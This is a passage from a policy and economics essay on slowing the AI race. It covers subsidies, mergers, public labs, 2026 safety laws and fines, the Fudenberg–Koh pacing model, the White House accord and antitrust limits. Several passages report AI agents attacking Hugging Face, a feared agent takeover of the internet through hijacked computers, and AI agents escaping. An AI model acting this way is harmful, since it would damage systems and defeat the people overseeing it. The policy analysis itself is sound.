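The effect of a subsidy on safety also depends on which firm gets it. When the tradeoff is large, it is better to help the stronger firm, because helping the weaker one catch up makes the race closer and more dangerous. When the tradeoff is small, helping the weaker firm can be safer. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidizing a firm that worries more about safety than its rivals often reduces safety unless the firm is much more worried than they are.

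The near-zero risk comes partly from an assumption that enough computing power can make any system safe. A government would also have to pick the right firm and trust it to stay careful after it had won. Restricting the subsidy to safety work wouldn't necessarily help, because a firm could use the free computing power for safety and move the same amount of its own from safety to capability research.

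California's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, would avoid much of this problem if it served university researchers, who are not part of this competition. The cluster is part of SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

### Fewer developers, or a public one

Governments could also limit how many firms take part in the race, for example by allowing mergers or restricting licences. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a crowded race shifts resources from safety to speed, so consolidation can make AI safer, though not in every case. Giving each firm more resources can also reduce the danger, but only when there are few firms. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda, one of the researchers, therefore suggests both limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain.

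Nobody knows how many firms is too many in practice, and a government that misjudged the number could subsidize the race it wanted to slow. In Polborn's earlier model, a merger that reduced three evenly matched firms to two would make the race more dangerous. Mergers also weaken price competition, and a mistake would be hard to undo because breaking up a merged company takes years.

A cautious public lab could reduce the danger from AI even though it would add a competitor. Suppose AI built by a private firm has a 60% chance of causing disaster, and AI built by the public lab has a 10% chance. If the lab has a 20% chance of building it first and the private firms behave as before, the overall risk falls to 50%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that private firms may also become more careful in response. But the lab has to put safety ahead of speed even when it is losing. If a government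 founded the lab to beat a foreign rival, it would probably race as the private firms do.

The lab also has to be good enough to have some chance of winning. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country moving in this direction, but Apertus, the public model that Swiss universities released in 2025, was far less capable than the leading private models. The developers of those private models therefore had little reason to change their plans.

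### The laws so far

Most of the new laws require disclosure and do not set a level of safety.

| | When it applies | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
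| **Illinois, SB 315** | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| **European Union, general-purpose models** | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | For the riskiest models: test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents |
| **United States, access before release** | Since June 2026, officially voluntary | Give the government access up to 30 days before release |

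SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI rejected the first accusation, in February (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). The second came in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. The group claimed that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Outsiders could make that accusation only because OpenAI had made a public promise, but punishing firms for breaking such promises also gives them a reason to promise less.

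Illinois's audit requirement could help with this problem, because an auditor can check whether a firm did what it reported. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first of its kind in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit makes a published framework more believable but does not strengthen a weak one.

The European rules go further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks. The European Union also has separate rules for firms that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, so it regulates both these firms and developers, as Laufer and colleagues recommend.

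The maximum fines differ widely. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

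The hypothetical firm gains $30 million by skipping its tests. A $1 million fine would not change its decision even if the firm were certain to pay it, but a $2 billion fine would if the firm thought it had more than a 1.5% chance of paying. Small fines can still encourage disclosure, because publishing a report is cheap and breaking the law is embarrassing, but they are much too small to outweigh the money a firm would lose from a delay.

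The US government's system comes closest to requiring permission before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let them return on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A government that can delay every developer's release removes some of the reward for rushing. But it rewards safety work only if developers know what approval requires, and this system has no clear public standard. The system also does little about danger before release, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

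Courts may weaken disclosure laws. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech. Sokhansanj expects similar arguments against other transparency rules, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing.

### Innovation, start-ups and foreign rivals

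Critics say that such laws delay useful products, and they are right that delay does harm. A regulator who is blamed for accidents but not for medicines that never reach patients will tend to demand too much caution. In the hypothetical firm's case, though, the delay prevents more harm than it causes. Regulators can limit excessive caution by setting stricter rules for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary errors, which firms can correct after release.

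Another objection is that regulation protects large companies. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be about 0.03% of revenue for a firm of Anthropic's size but 4% for one with revenue of $500 million. New York's law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to those above that threshold. These exemptions protect start-ups but do not help a mid-sized firm trying to catch up with the leaders. They also leave a gap if a small developer builds a dangerous model.

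Large firms may support regulation for reasons other than keeping rivals out. Bueno de Mesquita points out that they may want common rules because they feel less pressure to cut safety when their rivals can't cut it either. That motive is also selfish, but it can lead to a good rule. A better test is whether the rule would burden the firms that support it. Amodei's proposed legislation, for example, would make leading developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

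Developers could also move to a country with weaker laws, but they would still have to follow the rules that apply wherever they sell. The European Union's rules, for example, cover any developer that offers a model there, including American and Chinese ones. Few large firms would give up the European or Californian market to avoid publishing a safety framework. A very strict limit on training might make moving worthwhile, because a firm could train a model abroad and use it there for research without selling it. Jensen and colleagues note that a country may also regulate too little to stay ahead of its rivals, and a domestic law cannot remove that incentive.

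## Can rival firms slow down together?

Firms that would not slow down alone may do so if they expect their rivals to follow, because then none of them loses customers to the others and all of them face less danger. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down together, but the one agreement they signed set no limit on speed.

### When does pacing pay?

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model the problem with two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research advances and institutions prepare. If either firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, there is a hazard *λ* of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Otherwise there is no danger. In the simplest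 version, *λ* is constant.

A firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, their profits grow by *α − β* per period. If both pace, meaning that they advance exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by only *g(α − β)*, but there is no danger. With a discount rate of *r*, the value of a firm as a multiple of its current profit is

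*1/(r − g(α − β))* if both pace, and

*1/(r + λ − (α − β))* if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*

The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down. If *g* is 0.5 and *α − β* is 0.04, this loss is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so joint pacing is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 2% per period.

A leader gives up more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival, because the rival gives up nothing in return. If *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.06, a leader that drops to the threshold speed while its rival keeps racing gives up *(1 − g)α*, or 5% growth per period.

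These two figures explain the model's three outcomes. With a hazard of 1%, the firms race. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races does at least as well as it would in a joint race, which is better than pacing. With a hazard of 3%, slowing down is worth giving up 2% growth but not 5%. Each firm does what it expects the other to do, so they may both pace or both race. With a hazard of 6%, a leader would rather hold back for a while than run the risk, even if its rival never slows. Permanent racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

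Pacing is also harder if the firms start above the threshold, because they have to stop and remain in danger until safety catches up. With a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 10%, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about 2.6 periods. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would keep racing. This is discouraging for AI, since many employees of the leading developers already think their strongest models are unsafe to release.

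Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, pacing firms give up less growth, and the two cutoffs fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%. In Gan's race model, by contrast, labs speed up when safety research improves.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own profits. A danger that fell mainly on the public would not make two selfish firms pace, however large it was. They also assume the firms know the hazard, while real developers disagree about it. A developer that thinks the hazard is 1% will race against one that thinks it is 3%, even if agreeing on 3% would make both pace.

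### Hidden models

Pacing can collapse even when it is better for both firms than racing, because one firm might gain by racing while the other paces. If each firm can always see the other's capability, neither can gain this way. When one speeds up, its rival does too, so the first firm never gets a lead and both end up racing, which is worse for both.

The two conditions differ when firms can hide what they have built. Developers often use a model internally before they release it. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, a firm that abandons the slowdown can race unnoticed, build a lead and keep it after the rival responds. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same numbers as above, with a discount rate of 10%.

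| Hazard per period | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 14.3 | 12.5 | Never holds |
| **2.5%** | 11.8 | 12.5 | 2.2 periods |
| **3%** | 11.1 | 12.5 | 4.8 periods |
| **4%** | 10.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 periods |
| **6%** | 8.3 | 12.5 | Any delay |

With a hazard of 2.5%, both firms prefer pacing, but pacing fails if one of them can hide its progress for three periods. With a hazard of 6%, secrecy does not matter, because a firm would not want to break away even if nobody noticed.

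Independent evaluators working inside a company can shorten the delay, but only if they report what they see to people outside it. In November, METR reported that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A rival could hardly have learned this from Anthropic's products.

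### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on ways of pacing AI. The letter had 1,386 signatures by September, but it did not commit the employees' companies to anything.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believed that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

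Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. Only Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators took effect immediately.

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name President Trump prefers for AI. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

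- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

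On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) explains that testers could block internal training as well as releases, and that a model above a certain level of capability would need matching progress in safety. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

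Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said it would extend the delay if its safety work was not ready. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 people to safety and security. According to Parekh, Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

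| | Main proposal | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| **July letter** | Government support for tools to pace AI | Nothing |
| **September essay** | Evaluators, then limits on speed at home and abroad | Anthropic promises to admit evaluators |
| **White House accord** | Four layers of controls and audits | Six companies promise to adopt them, with no penalty if they don't |
| **November outline** | A law with five parts | Anthropic waits 14 days and delays one model, but can change its mind |

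Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the November call for guardrails. However, Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day. They had already been recovering after falling below the offering price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors will always sell shares in a company that slows down. Investors may have expected a six-week delay to cost little, or hoped that rivals would have to follow.

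### Why the accord leaves the race unchanged

Gan concludes that the White House accord does not slow the race, because each lab can still use as much computing power for capability research as it likes. Signing does not reduce what a lab gains by finishing a month sooner. Even if the four layers became compulsory by law, each lab would still choose its own speed.

The accord could also reduce risk by making labs do more or better safety work. Gan's earlier results suggest that labs would cancel part of this gain by going faster. The model can't show how well the audits would work.

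Gan also thinks a voluntary promise to slow down would fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it. This conclusion is less secure, because the labs in Gan's model never react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can keep each other slow if the danger is large enough and they learn of cheating quickly. The accord may not help labs learn of cheating, because outside auditors will see models before release but no one has to publish what they find.

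A limit on capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe much more if it applies to every lab. The table gives the chances in Gan's model, where three labs that use half their computing power for capability research face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Limit on capability research | One lab keeps to it | All three keep to it |
|---|---|---|
| **10% of computing power** | 68% | 52% |
| **5%** | 65% | 40% |
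| **0.06%** | 57% | 6% |

A bill introduced in California on December 8 would set a limit of this kind. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It would also bar them, for a set period, from using a new model to automate that research. The bill would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Lifland and colleagues support it and have advised one of its sponsors. Unlike the accord, the bill would limit speed directly, but it is only a proposal.

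### Checking that rivals have slowed down

Cheating on an agreement to slow down becomes more tempting as more firms keep it, because the cheat faces slower rivals. In Gan's model, a lab that starts level with two rivals and secretly gets six months ahead raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%.

How easy cheating is to detect depends on what the agreement limits. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model, so checking a limit on research requires internal logs and people who can verify them. A 60-day wait requires even closer inspection, because evaluators would have to know that the new model existed, when its training ended and whether any researcher had used it since. A firm could also get around any limit on computing power by using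 a better algorithm that produces the same progress with fewer chips.

Trump told companies to police themselves, but critics say they should not. The public seems to share the critics' distrust. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Boeing's history supports this distrust, since many of the employees who certified its aircraft for the government said they felt undue pressure.

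Embedded evaluators are a partial answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors work for the government and can order a bank to change. METR has access to Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to this. The best reply to the critics is that Amodei isn't asking the public to rely on this arrangement for long. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the federal government to be able to pause AI training. The critics' description will remain accurate, though, if Congress does nothing.

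### Is it legal for competitors to slow down together?

Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back better products. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting guilt and agreed not to collude on such delays. Such a delay would have harmed public health, which shows why courts distrust agreements of this kind.

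Good intentions are not a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and said only Congress could make an exception on those grounds. AI developers who agreed to train more slowly because racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

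Standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case, weighing benefits against harm to competition. The accord's regular meetings may still raise antitrust concerns, although its commitments cover safety controls rather than speed.

Firms could slow down without an agreement. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never sign anything, but watch each other and respond. American law generally allows a firm to copy what it sees a competitor do. But when a firm has publicly offered to raise prices if a rival does too, regulators have treated the offer as an illegal invitation to collude, so a firm that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do also takes some risk. A law that sets the limit removes this problem, because firms can obey it without agreeing on anything with each other.

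The economic objection is harder to resolve. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. A slowdown would let today's leaders sell each product for longer before a better one replaced it, and they would spend less on research. In Fudenberg and Koh's economic model, firms slow down because it is more profitable than racing.

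One test that separates pacing from a cartel is whether smaller rivals may catch up. In the model, the leader gives up its advantage by waiting while the firm behind keeps racing, whereas a cartel would hold both back. Amodei's outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier, which is a point in its favour. A pacing rule should also leave prices alone, so that companies still have to compete for customers with the models they have. These limits only reduce the problem, because customers would still wait longer for better models.

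### New entrants and China

An agreement between today's leaders protects the public only until another company overtakes them. It therefore has to cover any company that reaches a certain capability or level of spending, not just its signatories. The threshold also needs regular revision as training a model of a given strength becomes cheaper.

Chinese developers are the most important labs outside an agreement among American ones. According to Parekh, Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. Suppose the lead is nine months and the American labs cut their speed by half. Chinese labs that keep going at full speed will catch up after 18 months, during which the American labs will have made nine months of progress. The agreement will therefore have delayed the frontier by nine months. A slower pace would use up the lead sooner but cause the same delay.

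American companies therefore can't delay the frontier by more than their lead without falling behind. That lead, six to twelve months, is about half of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Critics who say that China would not stop are right that this limits what American firms can do together.

The limit is less strict if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, because Chinese labs that learn from American models and research would also slow down when there was less to learn from. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which could lengthen the lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed him all year on China and open-source AI, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Export controls may also make China less willing to cooperate, since it would be agreeing to slow down while another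 country held it back.

The best reply is that China also has something to lose. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. If both governments believed that racing carried a high enough risk of a disaster that would ruin them both, each would have a selfish reason to pace. But the two countries can hide projects from each other for longer than two American companies can, so pacing would need either a greater danger or much better inspections.

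Cold War rivals agreed to limit weapons, with mixed success. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1972 governments banned biological weapons with no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. AI data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories, but the work inside them is harder to identify than a nuclear explosion.

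So far, the two countries have done much less than this. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

### Making victory worth less

Firms would need less supervision if they had less to gain by cheating. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. In a model by Bova and colleagues, firms often benefit from joining such a clause, and more often when the race is more dangerous, because each firm is safer if its rivals have less reason to cut corners.

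In Gan's model, the race became much safer when the prize fell from half of what the labs stand to gain to a quarter. To achieve that cut, the clause would have to make the winner give away two-thirds of the prize, because the rest of the labs' value stays the same. Developers also want more than profits. A clause does nothing about the power or fame that comes from building the most advanced AI first, and a company that had just won both might be hard to hold to its promise.

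Giving the money to the losing companies would further reduce the incentive to race, since each would then profit from a rival's success. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this would mean lower enmity. Shareholdings can have a similar effect. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, so it would have gained something if Anthropic had won.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading project would have one fewer rival and more researchers to work on safety when the danger was greatest.

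But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough. Its leaders would have to stop competing just when success seemed within reach, and its investors have put in far more money than they had in 2018. Some of the help, such as sharing research or computing power, could also need permission from antitrust regulators. The promise might even intensify the race among other companies, because the first careful company to get near the goal would also gain OpenAI's help. A binding contract between several companies, with an outsider to judge when the condition was met, would be more credible than one company's charter.

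### Is pacing too weak?

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic faces growing criticism from AI safety advocates who were once its closest allies. Some of the people who fear AI most think pacing accepts far too much risk. Anthropic's steps are small compared with what Amodei wants the law to require. Suppose a company finishes four much stronger models during an 18-month takeoff period. A 14-day wait after each would add at most eight weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add about 8 to 12 months, and less in practice, because researchers could keep using the older models while they waited.

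Even a one-year delay may not be enough. If Gan's three labs could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Their ideal takeoff period is more than four years longer than the one that results from racing. The 75% starting risk is very high, but for anyone who accepts it, a wait of a few months per model is at most a first step.

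Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. He also thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Someone who expects safety research to fail within a few years has no reason to accept this argument, since a delay that ends before researchers solve the problem only postpones the disaster.

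A ban would need nearly everything that pacing needs. For either, governments would have to find the data centres, inspect what runs on them, cover new companies and reach an agreement with China. Inspectors who can enforce a 90-day wait already know much of what they would need to enforce a longer stop. A weak agreement does harm if it persuades legislators that they have dealt with the problem. They can limit that harm by specifying in the law from the start which events would trigger a longer delay, such as a failed safety test or another escape by AI agents, so that companies do not have to negotiate in the middle of an emergency.
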